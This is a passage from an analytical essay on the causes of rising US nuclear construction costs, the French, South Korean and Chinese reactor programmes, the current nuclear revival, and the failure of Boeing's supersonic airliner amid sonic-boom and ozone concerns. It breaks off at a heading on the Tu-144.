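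Next they compared detailed government cost estimates from 1976 and 1987 for a single Westinghouse reactor design. The estimates divide a plant into 61 accounts. Indirect costs, meaning engineering, supervision, administration and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the cost increase. The reactor, turbines, pipes and the labour to install them made up the rest.

The 72% figure shows what utilities bought but not why they had to buy it, so it can't show that regulation wasn't the main cause, though people sometimes cite it for that. In 1988 the database's compilers blamed the growth in safety regulations, the constant design changes made in response, strict quality checks and low morale among workers. Much of the work of engineers and site supervisors on a nuclear project is proving that it complies with the rules.

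Eash-Gates and colleagues built a detailed model of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around a reactor. The building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. From 1976 to 1987 the design stayed the same, and the cost rose mainly because crews worked more slowly, installing about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour. After 1987 it rose mainly because of a new Westinghouse design, the AP1000, whose steel shell was five times as thick. The thicker shell was part of a safety feature that cools the reactor without pumps or operators.

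They then attributed roughly 30% of the increase to research and redesign, another 30% to direct interference from safety regulation, such as inspectors holding up work on site, and the remaining 40% or so to a general decline in site performance that no rule directly required. The Institute for Progress applies the 30% for safety regulation to the increase in whole-plant costs between 1976 and 1988, but the estimate covers only the containment building, over four decades. That building's direct cost was 3 to 4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987, so even the correct figure is weak evidence about the entire industry.

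Over the same period, the rate at which workers installed materials fell by about 14% across American construction, and five to six times as fast at nuclear sites. In a 1980 survey that the Institute for Progress describes, nuclear craft workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to crowding and coordination with other crews, and nearly 6 hours redoing work. Only the redone work points clearly to changing rules, although late design changes also disrupt deliveries and schedules.

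Falling productivity can explain only part of the rise in costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues' measurements start in 1976 and show the sharpest drop in 1979 and 1980, when costs had already been rising for about a decade.

### The regulatory ratchet

Many writers on energy and technology give one main reason for this rise, the regulatory ratchet. Each accident, near miss or new discovery leads the regulator to add requirements, and almost nothing ever leads it to remove them. Jack Devanney made this case in a book in 2020, and Jason Crawford brought it to a wider audience in his review, *Why has nuclear power been a flop?*

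Their argument centres on ALARA, the radiation protection principle that operators should keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". Devanney and Crawford object that "reasonable" has no fixed limit. If reactors become cheaper than coal, operators can afford more protection, so it becomes reasonable to demand more, until the cost advantage has gone. They also reject the assumption behind ALARA that even the smallest dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size.

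Devanney estimates that under better rules American nuclear electricity could cost 30 to 40 dollars per megawatt-hour instead of 70 to 120, compared with 50 for coal. Using his figures and others, AI Impacts estimated that replacing coal with reactors for a fifth of the country's electricity would save consumers about 16 billion dollars a year, or about 4% of what they spend on electricity. Replacing gas would save almost nothing. So even if the ratchet explains the whole cost problem, removing it would have made American electricity only slightly cheaper. AI Impacts estimated a much larger benefit from cleaner air, which would save thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year.

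The best evidence for the ratchet is that rules changed during construction. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst whose 1981 book the Institute for Progress quotes at length, found that the number of guides in which regulators set out acceptable ways to design and build a reactor grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Until the 1990s a utility could start building without a complete design and applied for its operating licence only at the end, so it had to meet any rules that had appeared in the meantime. Crews sometimes had to tear out finished work. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, workers needed a written report, an engineer's evaluation, a new drawing and an approval before they could move a pipe that clashed with a beam, and there were thousands of such changes.

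The 1971 Calvert Cliffs ruling is another plausible cause of delay. The federal court required the AEC, whose regulatory duties passed to the NRC in 1975, to review the environmental impact of every plant. But the ruling's effect doesn't stand out in the data. The quickest plants started in 1971 and 1972 still took about five years, and the jump in construction times came with plants started in 1973.

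The regulatory ratchet fits the timing of the cost increases better than any rival explanation. Rules multiplied from the late 1960s, when costs began to rise. A plant started in 1968 and finished in 1975 was built mostly under the new rules, so its cost should have risen even though construction began before most of them existed. High interest rates and the slump in demand both came too late to explain the higher costs of those plants.

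The size of the effect is much less certain. A 1980 study estimated that regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised the cost of a plant by 176%, to about 2.8 times its earlier level, but the total increase for plants started over the decade was about ninefold. Later rules, including those after Three Mile Island, must account for some of the gap, and slow construction and poor management for some of the rest. Estimates of the extra materials also conflict. The Atomic Industrial Forum said that rule changes in the 1970s had roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed per kilowatt. Oak Ridge National Laboratory put the growth in materials between the early 1970s and 1980 at 25 to 50%. The Forum represented the companies that were complaining about the rules, so the lower figure for materials is probably safer.

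Three facts count against the strong version of the argument, in which ALARA or excessive caution explains nearly everything.

The first safety regulations were inadequate. Nobody had considered earthquakes when designing nuclear plants until the proposal for Bodega Bay, close to the San Andreas fault, and there were no tornado requirements until a utility applied to build in a tornado area. Experts had thought a meltdown almost impossible, but one happened after relatively few years of reactor operation. Cooper argues in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* that the tension between safety and cost ran through the whole history of the American industry "for good reason". On this view, some early plants were cheap because they were not safe enough, and part of the later cost increase came from making plants safer.

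The Institute for Progress points out that every country has adopted ALARA, including those with lower construction costs, and so has the US Navy. The Navy has built more than 500 reactor cores under strict quality control, and it often keeps to its budgets by freezing designs early and repeating them. The first Virginia-class submarine cost about $2.8 billion, and builders later got the price below $2 billion, both in 2004 dollars. However, a 1961 study estimated that a nuclear surface ship would cost about one and a half times as much as an oil-fired one, which suggests that some of the expense would remain under any regulator.

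Plants built under the same regulator at the same time had very different costs. St Lucie 2 in Florida was under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and its owner finished it in six years for about 3,100 dollars per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars. That is about a third of the Institute for Progress's figure for plants started in the late 1970s. One plant can't prove much, and this one may have been unusually lucky, but it shows that the rules did not force every utility to take ten years.

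I don't expect anyone to work out exactly how much each cause contributed, because the causes made each other worse. New rules caused the most trouble for plants with unfinished designs, and plants that took longer to build were subject to more new rules.

### Vogtle 3 and 4

No one began building a new American reactor for about three decades after Three Mile Island. Then the owners of the Vogtle station in Georgia decided to add two reactors to the two already there. The project is a useful test because it lacked several of the problems of the 1970s. Interest rates were low for most of the construction period. Utilities now applied for a single licence to build and operate a reactor, with a complete design, which made the rules harder to change during construction. The new reactors' design, the AP1000, had 60% fewer valves and 75% less piping than a conventional one, and crews would lift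 large factory-made sections into place.

The first estimate for the two new reactors at Vogtle was 14 billion dollars. By 2020 it was 25 billion, or about 11,000 dollars per kilowatt. Shortly before completion, the Institute for Progress put the overnight cost at about 8,000 dollars per kilowatt and the cost with financing at nearly double that, or roughly 35 billion dollars in total. Press reports gave about the same total at completion. Unit 3 entered commercial service in July 2023 and Unit 4 in April 2024, both about seven years late. The project took about fifteen years from the first site work in 2009, or about eleven from 2013, when AI Impacts dates the start of construction.

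| | Vogtle 3 and 4 |
|---|---|
| First cost estimate | 14 billion dollars |
| Estimate in 2020 | 25 billion dollars |
| Final cost, with financing | roughly 35 billion dollars |
| Start of site work | 2009 |
| Commercial service | July 2023 and April 2024 |

The overnight cost was about 6,000 dollars per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. This was lower than for the plants started in the late 1970s, but about double the 2,950 dollars that the industry-backed study had projected in 2007. Koomey and Hultman had warned that same year against projections that differed greatly from the historical record.

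Regulation played some part. In 2009, seven years after Westinghouse had applied for approval of the AP1000, the NRC required changes to its containment building so it could withstand the impact of an aircraft. The single licence also backfired, because any departure from the approved design needed several more layers of approval. But many of the problems were ordinary. Workers placed reinforcing steel incorrectly, which delayed the work by six months. One contractor was not prepared for nuclear work. Factory-made sections arrived late or out of specification, and the compact design left too little room to install some of the equipment.

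Eash-Gates and colleagues found that crews at Vogtle and a sister project, VC Summer in South Carolina, installed steel three to four times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assumed, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. After thirty years without a new plant, few American managers, welders or suppliers had built one.

The owners of VC Summer abandoned its two unfinished reactors in 2017, after the estimated cost had risen from $9.8 billion to $25 billion. They had already spent $9 billion.

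## France, South Korea and China: where nuclear power grew

American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, but some other places kept building until reactors supplied a large part of their power. Advisor Perspectives' *Nuclear's Role in the Global Electricity Mix* (2026) puts the nuclear share of electricity at 68% in France and 30% in South Korea, compared with 18% in the United States. AI Impacts gives 60% for the Canadian province of Ontario and over 40% for Sweden and Ukraine. Fission can therefore supply much more than a tenth of a country's electricity.

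### The French programme of 1974

In 1969, before its nuclear expansion, France had only three commercial reactors, with a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, describes a dispute between two state bodies over which reactor to build. The atomic energy agency, the CEA, wanted its own gas-cooled design, while the national electricity monopoly, EDF, wanted the pressurised water reactor licensed by the American company Westinghouse. The government's PEON commission helped settle the dispute in EDF's favour in 1970.

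When oil prices jumped in 1973, PEON already had a large expansion in mind. Prime Minister Pierre Messmer then announced orders for about 13 GW of reactors within two years. According to AI Impacts, neither the public nor parliament debated the plan beforehand. Grubler attributes its success largely to the small number of people who had a say. The government, EDF and the CEA all recruited from the same few hundred state engineers, graduates of elite schools who moved between these bodies and knew each other well.

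Protests grew between 1975 and 1977 but subsided after some turned violent and it became clear they would not change the policy. François Mitterrand campaigned for the presidency in 1981 promising to halt new orders and hold a referendum. After he won, the promised national debate shrank to two days in parliament, and his government reduced the programme without ending it.

EDF ordered reactors in large batches of one design, starting with copies of a plant at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. Engineers who thought of an improvement had to save it for the next batch. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF, recalled that the standard answer was "right now, we change nothing". EDF also managed construction with its own engineers instead of hiring an outside firm, so it kept what it learned at each site.

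Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 of French safety regulators acting against the government's nuclear bodies. France had no independent safety authority until 2006. Builders therefore had the stable rules that American utilities lacked, but the public had little assurance that anyone would stop an unsafe project.

France connected about 50 GW of reactors to the grid between 1980 and 1990. Its reactors took an average of 76 months to build, compared with 108 months in the American sample that Koomey and Hultman studied. By 2000 France had 58 reactors, which produced about 400 TWh a year, close to 80% of the country's electricity.

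French planners overestimated demand just as the Americans did. In 1973 PEON forecast that France would use 750 TWh in 2000, but it used about 430. American utilities responded to the same mistake by cancelling orders. EDF cut back later and less sharply, and found ways to use the surplus. It exported about a fifth of its nuclear output and promoted electric heating, which builders installed in two thirds of new homes. It also learned to adjust its reactors' output to demand, which meant running them below full power.

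By the early 1980s EDF's debt was nearly twice its annual turnover, which few private utilities would have survived. Lower demand than forecast also raised nuclear power's share of electricity. If France had needed the 750 TWh that PEON forecast, the same reactors would have supplied little more than half of it.

### What the French reactors cost

*The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) concluded that French reactors became more expensive as EDF built more of them. It estimated that the cost of a kilowatt of capacity more than tripled, from about 4,200 francs in the mid-1970s to 14,500 in the mid-1990s, in 1998 francs.

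He had no costs for individual reactors, only EDF's total spending on reactor construction in each year. He divided each total among the reactors then under construction, assuming that spending on each one climbs to a peak and then falls. He tried 24 combinations of data and assumptions, and the increase ranged from 3 to 4.2 times. The largest part of the increase came after 1990, where his data were weakest, because too few reactors were under construction for a yearly estimate and he averaged the whole period into one figure.

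In 2012 the Cour des comptes, the French national audit office, published the cost of all 58 reactors. In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) compared these figures with Grubler's estimates, which were quite accurate for the early reactors but much too high for the last ones. The audited cost per kilowatt of the last pair of reactors was only about one and a half times that of the first pair.

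That correction slightly understates the rise in cost, because the last pair, at Civaux, was cheap for its design. The other pair of the same type, at Chooz, cost 1,635 euros per kilowatt, almost double the 836 euros of the first pair, at Fessenheim. The table shows the average of the audited figures for each series, along with Grubler's building times.

| Series | Reactor size | Reactors | Average building time | Average overnight cost per kW, 2010 euros |
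|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 900 MW | 6 | 63 months | 870 |
| CP1 | 900 MW | 18 | 65 months | 1,070 |
| CP2 | 900 MW | 10 | 67 months | 1,120 |
| P4 | 1,300 MW | 8 | 78 months | 1,280 |
| P'4 | 1,300 MW | 12 | 90 months | 1,220 |
| N4 | 1,450 MW | 4 | 126 months | 1,440 |

On these averages, the last series cost about 65% more than the first. Grubler's figure differs partly because his totals included interest during construction and the audited costs do not. But doubling the building time at 5% interest adds only about 15% to the total cost, so most of the difference comes from his estimation method.

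Even the corrected figures show costs rising with experience, though far less than in the United States, where they rose seven to nine times. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also looked for learning among reactors of the same type. Each reactor already built was associated with a cost about 0.6% lower for the next, while larger reactors cost more per kilowatt.

This is weak evidence for learning. It comes from only 29 pairs of reactors, and the later pairs were larger and took longer to build, so the effects of size, date and building time are hard to separate. Costs also varied widely within a single design, CP1, from about 820 euros per kilowatt at Gravelines to about 1,250 at Tricastin. The third pair at Gravelines cost a third more than the first. The French record supports the narrower claim that repeating a design kept costs from climbing as they did in America.

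Grubler blames the increase on France abandoning this policy. EDF wanted larger reactors, French manufacturers wanted French components, and the CEA wanted a wholly French design, which became the troublesome N4. He thinks safety improvements had little to do with it. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque disagree, because the reactors with fewer unplanned outages and emergency shutdowns had cost more to build. Some of the extra spending probably made the plants safer.

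France could not match its earlier performance when it started building reactors again. In December 2007, EDF began building a new type of reactor, the EPR, at Flamanville. The estimated cost was 3.3 billion euros at the start and 6 billion by 2011. According to Liu and colleagues, the audit office put the reactor's overnight cost in 2025 at more than 10,000 dollars per kilowatt.

### South Korea and China

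South Korea has the best cost record of the seven countries in the study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus. AI Impacts puts its construction costs at about a quarter of American ones. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Dead Yet* credits long production runs of mature designs, while *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) emphasises the gradual replacement of imported parts with Korean ones. The explanations fit together, since a domestic factory is worth building only if it will get a long run of similar orders.

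The Korean figures still lack an independent audit, and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit reactor parts is another reason for caution. The government had aimed for reactors to supply 60% of electricity. Although the reactors were cheap, the programme lost public confidence after the scandal and the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, and the share stalled at about 30%.

In a *Nature* Comment, a short article that argues a case, Liu and colleagues estimated that overnight costs in China had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level, while costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France between the 1960s and 2000s. Chinese firms usually finish a reactor in five to six years.

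Liu and colleagues give most of the credit to China's deliberate move towards domestic supply. From the 1990s China imported reactors while Chinese firms did the civil engineering and made the simpler parts. Between 2005 and 2010 Chinese manufacturers began making the complex, safety-critical components, and the country built about 30 reactors to two domestic designs. Some Chinese parts, such as tubes and charging pumps, cost half as much as imported ones. They also credit stable regulation, state planning and low-interest loans.

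In a seminar, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu said he took total investment from news stories, industry yearbooks and environmental impact reports, then subtracted interest at an assumed 3.5%. He tried to use final costs, including those of a plant at Taishan that ended up 70% over its first estimate, but he had no audited figures. The broad trend is plausible, but China has no equivalent of the audit that corrected Grubler's figures.

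Liu's main evidence for the role of domestic supply is that plants with a higher share of Chinese contracts cost less. Part of that pattern is automatic, because companies calculate the share from the value of contracts. If a plant has $60 million of Chinese contracts and $40 million of imports, its domestic share is 60%. If the same imports had cost $80 million, the plant would have cost 40% more and its domestic share would have been 43%, even with the same parts. The direct comparisons of component prices are better evidence.

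Liu thinks learning by doing explains little of the fall. He found no significant learning in one of the two domestic designs, and in the other he could not separate its effect from those of domestic supply and of building up to six reactors at one site. When China built the French EPR and the American AP1000 after Fukushima, the first units took longer to build and cost more there too.

Overnight costs exclude financing, but cheap finance greatly reduces the cost of Chinese nuclear electricity. Nye's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* lists low-cost capital for state-owned developers, tax rebates and long-term power purchase contracts as forms of support. In the first section's example, a plant that costs 6,000 dollars per kilowatt and takes six years to build needs about 91 dollars per megawatt-hour to repay its construction at 8% interest, but only about 43 at 3.5%.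 The state bears part of the difference by accepting a lower return on its money.

Even so, reactors supply only 5% of China's electricity, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). China's 64 reactors generated 448 TWh in 2025, more than the French fleet produced when it supplied close to 80% of French electricity, but China's total generation is much larger.

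### What France gained

**Power prices.** Grubler's figures give an average levelised cost of about 45 dollars per megawatt-hour for the whole programme, in 2008 dollars and at 5% real interest. That is close to the 50 dollars that Devanney gives for American coal power. Nuclear was always the cheapest option in official French projections until 1997, when one scenario showed gas matching it. French households have generally paid less for electricity than German ones, although taxes account for some of the difference. France got electricity at a competitive and steady cost, but it was not far cheaper than coal power.

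The largest gain from France's reactors was lower air pollution and carbon emissions. AI Impacts uses estimates of 25 deaths per TWh for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, with most of the fossil fuel deaths caused by air pollution. At those rates, generating 400 TWh a year would cause about 10,000 early deaths a year from coal, 1,200 from gas and 12 from nuclear power. Coal would emit some 320 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and gas about 200 million, compared with about 1 million over the life cycle of nuclear plants. These comparisons give upper limits on the benefit, because France would have generated less electricity without a surplus of reactors. Some of the benefit also went to neighbours who bought French power instead of burning fuel.

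**Oil imports.** The slogan of the time was "In France, we do not have oil, but we have ideas". Reactors can replace oil in power stations, but not in cars, lorries and aircraft. In 2007 France used 1.5 tonnes of oil per person, more than the 1.3 used in Italy, which had no working reactors. Grubler calls the reduction in oil dependence a myth, which goes slightly too far. France would presumably have imported more fuel without its reactors, even if much of it would have been coal or gas.

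An effect on the French economy as a whole is much harder to find. From the 1973 oil shock to the end of the century, income per person grew at about the same rate in France as in Germany, and a little faster in Italy, which had closed all its reactors by 1990. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of nuclear power, since reunification alone changed the German figures considerably. But the effect was probably too small to see anyway. If reactors saved France 20 dollars per megawatt-hour, the total would be 8 billion dollars a year, or about 0.3% of France's output in 2008.

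Germany's reactor closures provide a check from the opposite direction. A study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, cited by AI Impacts, found that closing half of the country's reactors added 1.6 billion dollars a year to the cost of running its power system and caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The deaths are a serious loss, but the added cost is less than a tenth of one percent of German output.

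France transformed its power system within about fifteen years by replacing most of its electricity supply with nuclear power, but its factories, offices and shops went on using electricity in much the same way as those in neighbouring countries. The clearest change in how people lived was electric heating, which EDF promoted because it had more power than it could sell.

### The world's reactors now

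Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at 17.5% in 1996 and has since fallen to 9% (Brinkman, 2025, *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2025 Nuclear energy worldwide in decline*), the lowest share in four decades (pv magazine, 2025, *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape*). The share fell because the rest of the electricity supply grew while nuclear output barely changed. Nuclear output set a record in 2024, but it beat the previous record, set 18 years earlier, by only 14 TWh.

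The World Nuclear Association's *Review of nuclear energy* lists 438 operable reactors in October 2025, while the independent status report counts 404 in operation at the start of 2026, according to RenewEconomy. Much of the gap comes from reactors that have been idle for years but that their owners have not formally closed. GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, counts 23 of these, 19 of them in Japan.

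The two sources also disagree on whether three or four reactors started up in 2025, though both report seven closures. Green (2026), in *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*, compares 4.4 GW of new reactors with 793 GW of new solar and wind. Green campaigns against nuclear power, and comparing capacities exaggerates the difference in output because reactors run for many more hours. But even if the solar and wind plants average a fifth of full output, they will generate about forty times as much electricity as the new reactors.

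Forecasts of a revival mix working plants with plans of very different reliability. World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) separates them, as of August 2026:

| Category | Capacity |
|---|---|
| In operation | 423 GW |
| Under construction | 82 GW |
| Planned, usually for the next 15 years | 114 GW |
| Proposed | 289 GW |
| Potential | 13 GW |
| Needed to meet government targets, with no project yet | 559 GW |

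The industry's forecast of 1,457 GW by 2050 is the sum of all these, minus about 20 GW of closures. More than a third of the total is not tied to any identified project. American utilities cancelled more than half of the reactors they had actually ordered, so much of the "planned" and "proposed" capacity will probably not be built. The association itself says that reactor construction would have to start at about six times the present rate to meet the targets.

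Capacity under construction is a firmer guide. It totals 82 GW, about half of it in China, and the association expects 54 GW to be running by 2030. China also accounted for nine of the eleven construction starts in 2025, and none were in the United States.

### The revival of 2025 and 2026

Governments and technology companies have nevertheless become much more interested in nuclear power. The United States aims to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050, and 38 countries have endorsed a goal of tripling the world's. Companies that run data centres want large amounts of electricity at all hours, but they are only part of the reason demand is rising. In its forecast, the International Energy Agency also attributes the growth to industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

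The quickest way to add nuclear power is to reopen a closed plant. Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner shut in 2019 because it was losing money. But few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart, so reopening them can add only a few gigawatts in the United States. Japan can add more by restarting its idle reactors.

Amazon and Google have invested in small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories and deliver in sections. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) count 62 such designs in development and five reactors in operation. They report that AI companies are seeking between 5 and 50 GW of additional power by 2028. The upper figure is nearly the combined capacity of all the reactors expected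 to be completed worldwide by 2030.

Guerra and Khlaaf say a nuclear plant usually takes 10 to 20 years to develop, so a reactor that a company orders now won't be ready in 2028. It might help in the late 2030s, if the data centres still need the power. EDF and the American utilities ordered reactors on similar expectations of demand in the early 1970s and ended up with too much capacity.

The White House issued an order to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on 23 May 2025. Regulators now face pressure to reconsider the ALARA principle for radiation exposure and its underlying assumption about small doses, as Devanney and Crawford have urged. Guerra and Khlaaf object that nobody has tested an alternative standard, that the reforms reduce the regulator's independence, and that the public would bear more risk for data centres that have not been shown to benefit it.

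The lack of a tested replacement is a serious objection. The argument about data centres is weaker, because the right limit on radiation doesn't depend on who buys the electricity, and a reactor that supplies a data centre leaves other power stations free to supply households.

They also oppose using language models to draft licensing documents, which Microsoft and others promote as a way to save time. They think a licence application is meant to make engineers reason about whether a plant is safe, and that a small mistake in it could have severe consequences. This objection applies fully to software that writes the safety argument, but much less to software that finds and formats old records.

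France, South Korea and China all built reactors faster than the United States while following the same ALARA principle, so their experience gives little reason to expect a large saving from relaxing ALARA alone. Their builders also had a long run of similar orders, a single coordinating body and cheap state loans, none of which a change to radiation limits would provide.

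## Sonic booms and Boeing's cancelled supersonic airliner

No country adopted supersonic airliners on the scale that France adopted nuclear reactors. Britain and France built Concorde, the Soviet Union built the Tupolev Tu-144, and the United States spent more than 800 million dollars on a Boeing design that never got beyond a wooden mock-up. Every programme faced two problems. An airliner needs far more fuel per passenger to fly faster than sound, and its loud sonic boom reaches the ground throughout supersonic flight.

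### Why a supersonic seat burns more fuel

An aircraft in level flight needs enough thrust to balance its drag. A Boeing 747 gets about 17 units of lift for each unit of drag, so its engines must push with about a seventeenth of the aircraft's weight. Above the speed of sound, the air ahead can't move out of the way in time and piles up into shock waves, which add drag. Concorde at cruising speed got only about 7 units of lift per unit of drag, so moving a tonne of Concorde one kilometre took about 2.4 times as much work as moving a tonne of 747 the same distance.

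Passengers and cargo also made up only about 6% of Concorde's weight, compared with 20% for a 747, so carrying each tonne of them meant flying about 17 tonnes in total instead of 5. Combined with the extra work needed to fly each tonne, this meant about eight times as much work per passenger. Concorde's engines partly offset this, because jet engines become more efficient at high speed. They turned about 41% of the fuel's energy into useful work, compared with about 33% for the early 747's engines. Concorde therefore burned roughly six and a half times as much fuel per passenger, within the usual estimate of five to seven.

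Supersonic airliners also have trouble at the low speeds needed for takeoff and landing. The magazine American Heritage (2000) attributes much of the difficulty to the conflict between the demands of supersonic and low-speed flight. The thin, swept wings that suit supersonic flight give little lift at low speed, so the aircraft needs longer runways and more powerful engines, which are also noisier.

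### Why the boom covers the whole route

An aircraft produces a sonic boom continuously for as long as it flies faster than sound, not just at the moment it "breaks the sound barrier". In *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposed rule, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains that shock waves form along the aircraft's length and merge on the way down into two, one from the nose and one from the tail. People on the ground hear a crack like thunder.

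The shock waves trail behind the aircraft in a cone, like the wake of a boat. At Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, the sides of the cone slope back at 30 degrees to the line of flight. If the air temperature were the same at every altitude, the boom from an aircraft 18 kilometres up would reach the ground about 31 kilometres behind it. The cone sweeps across the ground at the aircraft's own speed, and everyone it passes hears the boom once.

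A sonic boom is heard along a strip of ground roughly a mile wide for every thousand feet of the plane's altitude. A supersonic airliner flying from New York to Los Angeles at 55,000 feet would expose about 135,000 square miles to its boom on every flight, an area nearly the size of Germany. Flying higher makes the boom weaker but spreads it over more people.

Researchers measure a boom's strength as overpressure, the sudden rise above normal air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). Concorde's reached 1.94 psf, according to Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026). That is less than 0.1% of normal air pressure, but the pressure rises almost instantly, so the boom startles people and can crack windows.

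### The American programme

President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic transport, or SST, in June 1963, the day after the airline Pan Am reserved six Concordes. The government offered to pay 75% of the development cost, and later raised its share to 90%. Boeing had objected to contributing even a quarter, yet it paid for all of the 747's development, which is good evidence that it expected the 747 to sell better than the SST.

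Defense Secretary Robert McNamara led the committee that advised the president on the project. He thought only profit could justify the airliner and doubted it would make one. He also knew about the A-12, a secret spy plane whose builders were running into new problems with every increase in speed above Mach 2. McNamara put off choosing a design for as long as he could.

On the last day of 1966, after spending about $400 million, the US government chose Boeing's 2707 over a more conventional design from Lockheed. Officials had decided to let Concorde take the first sales and then win back the market with a better aircraft. The 2707 was to carry 250 to 300 passengers at nearly three times the speed of sound. At that speed, friction with the air would weaken aluminium, so Boeing had to use titanium.

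Boeing designed a swing wing to suit both fast and slow flight. It would extend outwards for take-off and landing and fold back for cruising. But the aircraft gained weight as engineers stiffened the structure and added small control surfaces near the nose, until it could no longer cross the Atlantic. Engineers moved the pivots to make room for fuel, but the aircraft then climbed badly and needed larger engines or wings, which added still more weight. In October 1968 Boeing gave up the swing wing for a fixed triangular wing, much like the one the government had rejected. Boeing's earliest date for passenger service was now 1978, while Concorde's builders were still promising 1972.

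The FAA expected airlines to buy about 500 American SSTs by 1990 if the aircraft could fly supersonically only over the sea, and roughly 1,200 if it could also do so over land. A ban on overland booms would therefore cut the market by more than half and raise the price of each aircraft. A manufacturer that spent 3 billion dollars on development would have to recover 2.5 million from each aircraft if it sold 1,200, but 6 million if it sold 500. Even the lower forecast looks far too high now, since only 14 Concordes entered service.

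Boeing started the 747 as a stopgap until supersonic airliners took over. Planners assumed it would end up carrying freight, so Boeing put the cockpit on an upper deck to let cargo load through the nose. According to American Heritage, the 747 held up to 452 passengers, flew profitably from 1970 and used less fuel than Concorde, which held about 100. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, later used this reversal as an analogy for computing.

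Past increases in travel speed gave people reason to expect more. According to American Heritage, the Boeing 707 crossed the Atlantic in seven hours, twelve times faster than the fastest liner, saving passengers about 77 hours. Concorde was about twice as fast as the 707 but could save at most another three and a half hours on the same trip.

### The Oklahoma City tests

American officials had reason to worry about booms before Kennedy's announcement. In 1962 a B-58 bomber crossed the country in about two hours, broke windows along the way and drew more than 10,000 complaints. The Air Force also flew tests over St Louis, where 35% of the residents interviewed found the booms annoying.

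The FAA and the Air Force then ran a longer test, hoping to show that people would get used to the noise. From 3 February to 30 July 1964, military jets made 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City, up to eight a day. Residents sent in about 15,000 complaints. Interviewers surveyed about 3,000 people three times during the test. At first about 90% said they could learn to live with eight booms a day, but by the last round only 73% said so.

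The Air Force made the booms stronger as the test went on, so this drop doesn't prove that people fail to get used to them. Even in the last phase the booms averaged only around 1.6 psf, weaker than Concorde's would be. They also came by day, residents knew they would stop, and many people in the city worked in aviation. A national airline network would have had none of these advantages, so 27% is probably a low estimate of the opposition it would have met.

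### Noise, ozone and the votes of March 1971

The physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, and his book on the subject sold more than 150,000 copies. He brought in the Sierra Club and other conservation groups, and by 1970 the SST had become one of the main targets of the new environmental movement. Sixteen prominent economists, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, also expressed reservations about the project.

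Airport noise hurt the design more directly. In late 1969 the Department of Transportation told Boeing that the aircraft would have to be 12 decibels quieter than earlier rules required, which meant a heavier engine and wing. Boeing now expected the SST to weigh 100,000 pounds more than a 747, cost twice as much, and carry two thirds as many passengers. It told the department that it no longer planned to produce the aircraft and that the government would have to pay for any further changes.

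The last objection concerned ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light in the stratosphere, where the SST would have cruised. In March 1971 James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, warned Congress that water vapour from the exhaust could thin the ozone and cause more skin cancer. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, made a stronger case in August, five months after Congress had voted. Jet engines produce nitric oxide, which takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes nitrogen dioxide. The nitrogen dioxide then gives that atom to a free oxygen atom and turns back into nitric oxide, which can destroy more ozone. Johnston calculated that a fleet of SSTs could cut the ozone layer by about half.

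Chemists still accept this reaction, but Johnston's estimate of ozone loss was much too high. A government assessment in the mid-1970s found a considerably smaller loss. After new laboratory measurements later in the decade, some models showed no loss or a slight gain, until further corrections brought back a modest loss. In the 1990s, NASA concluded from its research on a new supersonic airliner that engineers could deal with the problem. The fear was reasonable given what chemists knew in 1971, but ozone was a weaker reason to cancel the aircraft than it appeared.

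On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end the funding, and on 24 March the Senate refused by 51 to 46 to restore it. Six changed votes would have reversed the House result. This closeness supports the American Affairs reviewer's view that politics and alarming publicity did much to stop supersonic flight. But a different vote would have paid for prototypes of an aircraft that Boeing no longer intended to produce, so the campaign probably had more effect on when the project ended than on whether it did.

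Boeing's next supersonic airliner project supports the same conclusion. In the 1990s, the company worked with NASA on the High Speed Civil Transport, then dropped it even though there was no comparable public campaign against it. A company spokesman told American Heritage that "we can't close the price-cost loop".

The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973, two years after the votes, so the ban itself did not kill the 2707, though the likelihood of one had already hurt its prospects. The FAA said it wanted to protect people from booms and had no objection to speed itself. It banned supersonic speed because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and no one could reliably monitor booms from the ground. In 1978 the agency extended the rule to aircraft still out at sea because Concorde's booms were reaching the coast.

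### The Tu-144

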